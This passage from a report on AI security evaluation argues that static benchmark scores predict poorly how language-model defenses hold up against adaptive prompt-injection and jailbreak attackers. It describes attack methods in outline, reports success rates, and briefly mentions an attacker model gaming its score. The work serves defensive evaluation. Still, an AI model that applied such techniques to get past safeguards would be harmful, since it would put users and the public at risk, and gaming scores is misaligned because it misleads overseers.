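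Damianakis and Psounis cite a narrower case, a study by Rahman and Kim on stealing data from GPT-4o. One version of the attack never worked, while another with the same aim worked up to 100% of the time. The model would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that contained only the first version.

### What happens when developers optimize the score

Once a published score affects sales or reputation, developers have a reason to raise it, and it can become less informative as it goes up. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure becomes a worse guide once people make it their target.

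Optimizing for an average is especially likely to leave weak categories unfixed, because a percentage point counts the same in every category. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine categories and 60% in a tenth, for an average of 87%. With a month of work, its developer could raise either the weak category to 80%, for an average of 89%, or five of the stronger ones to 96%, for an average of 90%. A developer who wants the best score would choose the second plan, which leaves the weak category at 60%, so an attacker who knows about it still succeeds 40% of the time.

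In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, attackers adapt as well as developers. Developers concentrate on the weaknesses the test measures, so the easiest openings for attackers are the ones it misses. Attackers can find these without seeing the scores, by trying different attacks and keeping whatever works. Both behaviors weaken the link between score and robustness.

Improving a safeguard against a tested category of attack sometimes weakens it against an untested one. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic, which trained a model to recognize planted instructions in tool results. Early versions of the model became more likely to follow planted instructions in text that a user pasted in. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement.

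The same thing can happen with training data. Developers often collect successful attacks and train the next model to resist them. The automated attackers that produce this data are usually rewarded for success, not variety, so they tend to settle on a few methods. In an experiment by L. He and colleagues, also cited by Damianakis and Psounis, the added attacks clustered around two templates, and training on them raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns security teams that a bigger collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Those repeats would still raise a count of attacks found and fixed.

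A defense can also lower the average attack success rate while leaving most vulnerabilities open. Damianakis and Psounis discuss a comparison of three agent defenses by ASPIRE, an automated testing system. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

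Optimizing for a test isn't always harmful. Dabas and colleagues found that, with the amount of training data held fixed, models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better when the training examples covered a wider range of attack skills. If a score rewards that kind of breadth, optimizing for it might make a system stronger. It becomes a problem when the easiest way to raise the score doesn't strengthen the weakest category.

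### When an average would predict well

The average is misleading in the two-system example because B's scores are so uneven across categories and the attacker knows it. In practice, an average could still be a good guide under at least three conditions, each of which researchers could test.

Better general training, or a filter that inspects everything the model reads, might strengthen all categories together. If every system's weakest category sat about five points below its average, ranking systems by their averages would also rank them by their weakest categories. Researchers could check this by running a separate adaptive attack in each category on 20 systems, then calculating the rank correlation between the average score and the lowest category result. A correlation near 1 would support ranking systems by their averages, while one near 0 would be strong evidence against it.

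The evidence for a common cause is mixed. The strong correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found among safety benchmarks suggest that there is one. But benchmarks can agree because they all contain the same kind of static request, and their agreement is not evidence about categories that none of them tests. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) found that testing models with longer conversations as well as single prompts changed both their ranking and where they appeared to fail. Damianakis and Psounis also describe models' weaknesses as idiosyncratic and more dependent on the model's family and training than on its capability. If so, a generally better model is not necessarily better in its worst category.

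An average would also predict robustness if attackers couldn't find the weak category. They would then be like the random attacker in the table, against whom B's higher score does mean better protection. Finding a working attack is not trivial, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions in LLMail-Inject and another contest achieved their goal. But if attackers share what they find, only one of them has to succeed. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of attackers the same budget and show only one group the results by category. If both groups broke the systems at similar rates, either the weak categories would be hard to exploit or the attackers would be finding them without help. Records of which categories the uninformed group tried, and when, would show which explanation is right.

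The last condition is a small attack budget. An attacker with three attempts has little chance to search for weaknesses, and even a known weakness that works 5% of the time gives only a 14% chance of success over those attempts. System B is still vulnerable to an attacker who already knows its weak category, where at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time. A defender can sometimes impose such a limit. Suppose every failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the operator notices and permanently shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps going until success or exclusion then breaks System A about 34% of the time, instead of almost certainly, and breaks System B through its weak category 87% of the time.

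Testers can check whether this condition holds by plotting the attack success rate against the number of attempts for several systems. If the systems keep the same order from one attempt to several hundred, the number of attempts matters little for ranking them. If the curves cross, a ranking based on single attempts is valid only for attackers who stop before the crossing. An operator would also need to know how many attempts an outsider can make before someone notices. For the buyer's assistant, that depends on whether anybody reads the logs of suspicious emails.

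## What happened when adaptive attackers tested defenses that had scored well?

Most of the defenses broke. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly taken defenses that did well in their developers' own tests and retested them with attacks designed against those defenses, first for image classifiers and later for language models and agents. However, the results support a narrower conclusion about coverage scores than they might seem to.

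### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting such images and bypassed them all. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, the signal that standard attacks follow to find a change that fools the classifier. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

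By 2020, developers knew that they should test against adaptive attacks, and many tried to. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues then picked 13 defenses from leading conferences and broke all 13. The developers' own adaptive tests had been too weak, so how much it means that a defense "survived adaptive attacks" depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to teach lessons about testing, so their result can't be used to estimate how often published defenses fail.

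### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The 14 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defenses of four types:

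- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model.
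- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that the agent takes both times.

The study defines three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output probabilities, and black-box with only its final answer. The researchers set no deliberate limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, regardless of how much computation that took.

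They used four kinds of attacker and chose whichever they thought most promising for each defense. They used a gradient attack, which needs white-box access, only against RPO. A reinforcement-learning attacker, itself a language model, had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item and learned from its scores. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. A search attacker had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and used one model to propose new attempts and another to grade earlier ones. The fourth kind was human attackers in a public contest.

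The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of items against RPO, and the gradient attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded on 100% of items against Circuit Breakers and in every tested case against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues still got the defended model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. They checked the successful attacks by hand, which was sensible because their attacker had at one point learned to raise its score against StruQ in a way that showed nothing about the defense.

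The researchers tested the other eight defenses against the search attacker on 80 scenarios from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. They also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, so the static and adaptive results are directly comparable. The base model is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, which covers MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defense | Type | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
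|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 |

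The fixed-attack rates come from the researchers' own runs, and several are higher than the developers' figures. Most of the 12 developers had reported attack success rates near zero, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on AgentDojo. With Gemini as the base model, some of the defenses did little even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%.

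The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they slightly understate the effort needed. Even so, successful attacks on a filter usually took a few dozen attempts, far fewer than the 800 available.

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. Together, they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker attempted, people collectively broke all of them and the search broke 69%. This comparison favors people because it combines the results of hundreds of participants. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

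Most individual submissions to the contest failed, though. For five of the defenses, the researchers ran the same task with and without the defense on six model configurations each, which helps show how much the defenses contributed. In 17 of these 30 pairs, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. The defenses probably didn't make matters worse, since the people who attempted the two versions may have differed in skill or experience. But that count is hard to reconcile with a strong protective effect. MELON was the exception. The attack success rate was lower with MELON in five of its six pairs, and fell from 11.1% to 0.4% for one configuration of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

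### Did the static scores at least rank the defenses?

Static scores could be far too optimistic and still rank defenses correctly, which is all that the modest claim about prediction requires. The developers' original figures can't show whether they do. Those figures come from different benchmarks and base models, so 1% for one defense can't be compared with 2% for another.

The AgentDojo runs are a better test because seven of the defenses can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested each of the seven on four models. The next table gives the rank correlation, calculated from their results, between the fixed-attack rate and the adaptive rate.

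| Base model | ASR, fixed attack (range) | ASR, adaptive search (range) | Rank correlation, 7 defenses | Without PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–28% | 71–99% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 0–6% | 64–99% | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–35% | 61–100% | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47–81% | none possible | none possible |

With only seven defenses, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The agreement also depends heavily on one defense, PIGuard, which came first or joint first on both measures with three of the four models. Without it, the correlation disappears for two of them. With Gemini, PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so part of its resistance may come from blocking much of the agent's input, whether or not it contains an attack.

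GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of why a fixed attack can't rank defenses when its success rate is near zero. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defense, so all seven defenses tied for first place. The adaptive search then succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI.

Small differences near zero are also mostly noise. On 80 scenarios, a rate of 1% means that the attack worked once. A defense that truly lets through 2% of fixed attacks has a 20% chance of letting through none on such a test, and could easily score better than one that lets through 0.5%. A developer could reduce the noise by running thousands of fixed attacks, but the correlations above give little reason to assume that resistance to those attacks carries over to adaptive ones.

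### Agents and commercial chatbots

Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses for AI agents. Their adaptive attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured what happens as an attacker makes repeated attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model has a job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, and a program checks whether it does something forbidden. An attacking model controls part of what the defending model reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's reply and the score after each one. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time. Three commercial models played both roles, and each combination of attacker, defender and scenario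 was run five times, for a total of 945 battles.

Scoring only the first round would have missed nearly all the failures. In that round, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed in 0% of battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 1%. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the battles stopped. The numbers depend on the scoring. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, and a broader definition of disclosure raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152.

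The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested commercial chatbots in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, investigators obtained information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that could help someone plan an attack on people or the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing content or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques in less than 12 hours per platform. They then checked the information with experts and through their own research and surveillance. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

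*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), an article about the full report, says that the investigators began with prompts prepared from government, nonprofit and academic sources, and that these prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded with follow-ups they improvised from each platform's answers. The article also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. That is a 99% pass rate per response, but the investigators still got what they were looking for.

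Four conversations are too few to establish a success rate, and the GAO did not publish which platform was which. The companies have also changed their products since the spring. The GAO test still adds realism because it involved complete commercial products with live safeguards, and, by Brinsa's account, the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI.

### Weak prototypes and generous budgets

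The 12 broken defenses were not all academic prototypes that nobody relied on. StruQ and Data Sentinel came from research papers, and three of the four filters are small classifiers of an older design, but Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The search broke 90% of scenarios behind it on Gemini, the same as for Protect AI. The base model made more difference than most of the defenses did. The search broke 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, and between 71% and 99% on Gemini with one.

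None of the 12 defenses was the full set of safeguards that a leading developer puts around its own model. Nasr and colleagues report that they also got past combinations of filters, but attacks on layered safeguards are a separate subject.

The results for these 12 defenses don't show that no defense works, because the researchers left out a family of defenses, including one called CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. Planted instructions then can't change which steps the agent takes, so this design would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do.

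The objection about budgets applies less to the number of attempts than to the attacker's access. Anyone with a script can make a few dozen attempts per scenario. The feedback was much less realistic. After every attempt against the filters, the search attacker learned whether the filter had flagged it and how confident the filter was. An outsider who emails the buyer's assistant learns neither, and may not see a reply at all. Knowing how the defense worked also helped the search, which reached 76% against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without being told about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of it.

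An attacker with poor access to a system can sometimes make up for it by practicing on a copy. Jain and colleagues tested this by saving the inputs from 62 successful battles and replaying them. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the same model and 12% against the other two models. Practice is therefore useful if the attacker can obtain the system the buyer uses, which is easy for a filter that anyone can download and harder for a private configuration.

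The replay experiment also helps explain why static scores look so good. A static test usually consists of attacks that worked on other systems. Every sequence in the replay had broken a current model, but seven out of eight trials failed when the target changed. A new system can therefore score well on proven attacks merely because they were made for a different one.

### Adaptation or repetition

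The large gaps in these studies have several possible causes. Nasr and colleagues compare one fixed attack with up to 800 adaptive attempts, so the adaptive attacker had more tries, more feedback and a better method. The comparison between round 1 and round 15 has the same flaw. If an attacker had a steady 1% chance against Gemini in each round, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 14% without any learning, which isn't far below the 16.8% that Jain and colleagues measured.

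They ran a control to separate the two. On three scenarios, one attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies to them, while another also had 15 attempts but could see neither. The attacker with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the attacker without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defending model approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Excluding them, the result is 11 to 0. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

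This was one small experiment, though, and the losing attacker may have been weaker than necessary, because a model that can't see its earlier attempts may try nearly the same thing 15 times. An attacker with a list of 15 deliberately different attempts, fixed in advance, would be a fairer test of repetition and might have won some of those battles.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) built low-compute detectors, called probes, that read a model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They first tested the probes with an attacker that revised each attempt in response to feedback. It did not do significantly better than an attacker that made a single attempt per request, so they kept the simpler version.

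The two findings may be compatible. In the 21 scenarios, first attempts almost never worked, so an attacker had to learn from failure to succeed. Against Google's detectors, single attempts already succeeded often, so feedback had less to add. That explanation is a guess, since nobody has run both kinds of attacker on both kinds of target. It also doesn't fit Damianakis and Psounis's results for Claude Haiku 5.5, where first attempts rarely worked either and adaptation still added almost nothing.

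Google's results suggest that a third factor is whether the attack is new. Kramár and colleagues compared publicly known jailbreaks with newly generated attacks, both built from short requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks and 42.5% of the new attacks, even though each new attack was a single attempt that did not adapt to the probe. Rewriting may have made some requests less clearly harmful, but they used an automated judge to remove those that no longer led to harmful answers.

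Detectors' rankings on known jailbreaks didn't predict their rankings on fresh attacks well either. Google tested 16 detectors, counting both probes and language models. The rank correlation between their miss rates on known and fresh attacks, calculated from the published results, is 0.22. The plain attention probe ranked second on the known jailbreaks and 13th on the fresh attacks. The detectors differ in how often they flag harmless requests, which makes the comparison less clear. If anything, though, that difference should raise the correlation, because a detector that flags nearly everything misses few attacks of either kind.

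Memory can also help the defender. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds in another control, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. Tests that allow 15 or 800 attempts model a defender that learns nothing from being attacked. That is a fair description of a chatbot that starts every session from scratch, but a company that reads its logs can learn from the attacks.

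### From static scores to coverage scores

These studies compare how often adaptive attacks succeed with how often fixed attacks or first attempts do. None of them tested a coverage score, so they are not direct evidence about control coverage or test coverage. Nobody counted how many taxonomy categories each of the 12 defenses covers and checked whether defenses with higher counts had fewer successful attacks.

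These results undermine any pass mark based only on static attacks. A buyer who required a static attack success rate of zero would have accepted MELON on Gemini, where the adaptive search broke 89% of scenarios, and GPT-5 Mini with no defense, where it broke 75%. Many scorecards mark a category as passed when a system resists a fixed set of attacks, so the same doubt applies to every category on those scorecards. The vendor's 98% average is a score of this kind. Control coverage requires even less evidence, since each of the 12 defenses would have counted toward it as soon as someone installed them.

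The evidence against using static scores to rank defenses is weaker. Researchers mostly picked defenses that had scored well, because breaking a strong defense makes a better paper. Systems with poor static scores might do worse under adaptive attack, perhaps much worse, but these studies would hardly show it because they tested so few of them. The few undefended systems in the AgentDojo runs weakly suggest that this is the case. On Gemini and Llama, the search broke every scenario when there was no defense, and somewhat fewer with most of the defenses.

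## Do benchmark scores rank AI models in the order that stronger attackers do?

Benchmark scores only roughly match the order that stronger attackers produce. In studies that measured the same models both ways, inexpensive benchmarks often separated very weak models from strong ones but were poor at ordering the strong ones, and the two methods ranked a few models in opposite order. The evidence is thin because each model needs results from both a benchmark and a stronger attacker, and the studies cover about twenty models at most. All of the benchmark scores are pass rates or attack success rates, so these studies, like the tests of defenses, are more informative about the vendor's 98% average than about its 95% control coverage.

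### From plain requests to known attacks

A very weak attacker copies a known jailbreak and tries it once. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared that attacker with someone who simply asks. They sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. The attacker has black-box access. The attacks are static, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train against them.

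Each model gets one grade for plain requests and another under attack. As in MLCommons' chatbot benchmark, every grade except the top one depends on how the model's rate of unsafe responses compares with a reference model's. A model earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference's, "Good" if it is less than one and a half times the reference's, "Fair" if it is less than three times, and "Poor" otherwise. If the reference model gives unsafe responses 10% of the time, "Good" covers rates above 5% and below 15%.

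The benchmark's other measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. A model with a small gap can still fail often under attack. For example, a model that gives 30% unsafe responses both times has a gap of zero, but it fails far more often than a model that goes from 2% to 12%, which has a gap of 10 points. The grade under attack is therefore more useful to a buyer than the gap.

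Also, almost none of the eight models had a gap close to the average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these three recognized the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave answers that the judge misread.

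The automated judge's error rate in the main test is unknown, and a modest error could account for much of a 7.57-point gap. On a set of 859 responses that people had labeled (one person labeled all but 40 of them), the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have raised fewer false alarms in the main test, where the overall unsafe rate under attack was 18.65%, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report a higher rate even if every response were safe. Perhaps this is because plain refusals are easy to recognize and were more common in the main test. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise, although they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

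In the results by hazard, the rank correlation between the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests and the rate under attack is 0.48, calculated from the published rates. With 11 hazards, it would have to reach about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level. Violent crimes had the lowest rate for plain requests, 1.56% (three responses out of 192), but the rate under attack was 16.67%, more than ten times as high. Sexual content had the highest rate for plain requests, 20.31%, so a developer who used those results to decide what to fix would have started there, although under attack it was in the safer half of the list.

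The correlation compares hazards pooled over eight models, so it doesn't show whether the models rank in the same order under stronger attacks. The choice of requests may also have weakened the correlation. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models in a screening test, and among those they favored the ones that most models handled safely. This probably made the hazards look more alike than they are.

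Even a static attacker who knows which category of attack works best can succeed nearly twice as often as the 18.65% average. The most effective category produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and the least effective 12.0%.

### Which benchmarks track resistance to jailbreaks?

A buyer who can find only one safety score for a model might hope that it stands in for the others. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested that hope on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran four benchmarks for AI agents with the official code:

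- **AgentHarm** measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes.
- **InjecAgent** and **AgentDojo** measure resistance to prompt injection. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to use.
- **R-Judge** measures whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behavior in records of what other agents did.

Wang and colleagues measured a separate outcome by sending the models 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak templates, which is another static attack. They calculated how well each benchmark agreed with the jailbreak results after adjusting for the models' scores on two tests of general and scientific knowledge.

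AgentHarm's ranking of models came closest to the stronger attackers' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 19 models. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be slight or almost perfect. The interval is wide partly because the 19 models come from only eight developers, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Two more models could not run AgentHarm properly. If they had run it and both scored well, the interval would include zero.

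The agreement is also less surprising because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues call the result convergent evidence for that reason. The result still supports a limited use of such scores, since a model that readily carries out harmful tasks is probably also easier to jailbreak with known methods.

The other benchmarks did not reliably predict jailbreak safety. InjecAgent's correlation with it was 0.21, and R-Judge's was −0.11 or −0.20 depending on the scoring rule, none of them distinguishable from zero. This matters for the buyer's assistant, which faces both jailbreaks and prompt injections, because a good result on one gives little reason to expect a good result on the other. Over the 18 models with scores on both AgentHarm and InjecAgent, the rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published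 figures, is −0.24. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and 17th on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

R-Judge is also flawed because a program that answers "unsafe" to every record gets a headline score of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

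They also report an early mistake. With the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to rank models in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what two unrelated rankings would produce by chance.

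### Random search and expert search

The best case for scores that take little effort to produce comes from FAR.AI's public leaderboard of model safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random as a low-effort search, and an experienced attacker put together 500 by hand as a better one.

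They were looking for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on most requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, plus cyberattacks, with 72 requests for each. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they used all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

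The table below shows the results for four developers' flagship models in July 2026. The costs are what an attacker who already had FAR.AI's tools would expect to spend on random search to find one universal jailbreak. The lower bound for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert search (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
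|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least $14,000 |

The models fall into two tiers, and both searches put them in the same order. Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates for the two weaker models in each of the five domains. Across those ten model-domain pairs, the rank correlation between random and expert search was 0.93 (rough 95% interval 0.7 to 0.98). They conclude that the expert succeeded more often at the same weak points instead of finding new ones. If that is generally true, a developer could find its weakest domain with a script and a few hundred dollars.

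The random search ranked the models in the same order as the expert's attacks did, but its success rates were far lower. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

There are also three reasons to be cautious about the 0.93. The ten pairs come from only two models, so they are not ten independent tests. The two searches used the same building blocks, requests and judge, which makes them more likely to agree. The expert was a stronger attacker than the random search, but it couldn't adapt its attacks to the models' responses. Timm and colleagues left out every method that does this, because running such a search for each attack and request would have taken too many resources.

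That omission matters most for the highest-ranked models. Timm and colleagues note that iterative attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. They also found no universal jailbreaks in two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so four of the seven models tied at zero. These models could still have many undiscovered universal jailbreaks. If 300,000 of 100 million combinations (0.3%) were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time.

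A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if no known or easily found attack of these kinds reliably gets operational help in the five domains. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use defenses that would have stopped the attacks. They add that a model that passes may still be insecure. Using a low-effort static test to rule a model out is therefore more defensible than using it to certify one.

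### From fixed prompts to adaptive attackers

Conley and Chang tested the largest set of models with both static and adaptive attacks. Their employer, Cisco, sells AI security products. They sent the same 2,006 fixed prompts to each of 15 commercial models. They also attacked each model in conversations where the attacker could change approach after every answer. The table shows nine of the models, ordered by their results on the fixed prompts.

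| Model | ASR, fixed prompts | ASR, adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning scored almost the same on the fixed prompts. Against the adaptive attacker, Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

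Conley and Chang give exact rates for some models and a range for others, which is enough to calculate approximate rank correlations. Over 13 of the models, the correlation between the two tests is between 0.51 and 0.63. Without Amazon's three Nova models, it is between 0.68 and 0.95. Dropping a family after seeing that it weakens the correlation is not good practice, but it shows where the disagreement comes from. Of the other ten models, the five Claude and two GPT models had low rates on both tests, and Gemini and the two Grok versions had high rates on both.

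The fixed prompts were much less informative within the stronger group. On those prompts, the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by about half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error, but the adaptive attacker succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5.

The Nova results warrant some caution. An adaptive attacker can start with the fixed prompts, so a competent one should do at least as well as they do. The adaptive attacker instead did much worse against all three Nova models, which suggests that its conversations covered topics those models handled more easily, or that it didn't use methods that would have worked. Conley and Chang chose some of the fixed prompts because those prompts had high success rates, and the two tests also seem to cover different topics. The adaptive sample is also fairly small, with about 97 conversations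 per model. Nova 2 Lite may therefore be less robust than its 7.9% suggests.

Static tests have trouble telling strong models apart, and NIST's analysis of an attack contest helps explain why. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way around. A benchmark made of attacks that succeeded against weak models will therefore tend to give every strong model a score near zero. The first-round results of Jain and colleagues were similarly uninformative. NIST's finding also suggests building static tests from attacks that succeeded against the strongest models available.

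### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was an AI model with black-box access and no human help. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different developer, rated the response harmful. Franco first tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and added the point release Fable 5.1 some months later.

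| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, static attacks | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| ASR, one rewritten attempt without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| ASR, adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, rewritten attempts and adaptive search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of those attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR of rewritten attempts, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
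| ASR of adaptive search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

For Opus 4.8, the adaptive rate is 50 times the static rate, partly because the two are counted differently. Franco tried six static attacks on each request and divided the successes by all 46,956 attempts, whereas each request counts once in the adaptive rate, however many steps the search takes. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most about 1.0% of the requests, and the adaptive search succeeded on at least eight times as many. For Fable 5, the same calculation gives a ratio of at least 23.

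The static attacks ranked the two models in the same order as adaptive search, with Fable 5 failing less often on both tests. With only two models, a random ranking would be right half of the time. The static attacks also exaggerated Fable 5's advantage, since Opus 4.8 failed more than four times as often as Fable 5 under static attack but only 1.7 times as often under adaptive search.

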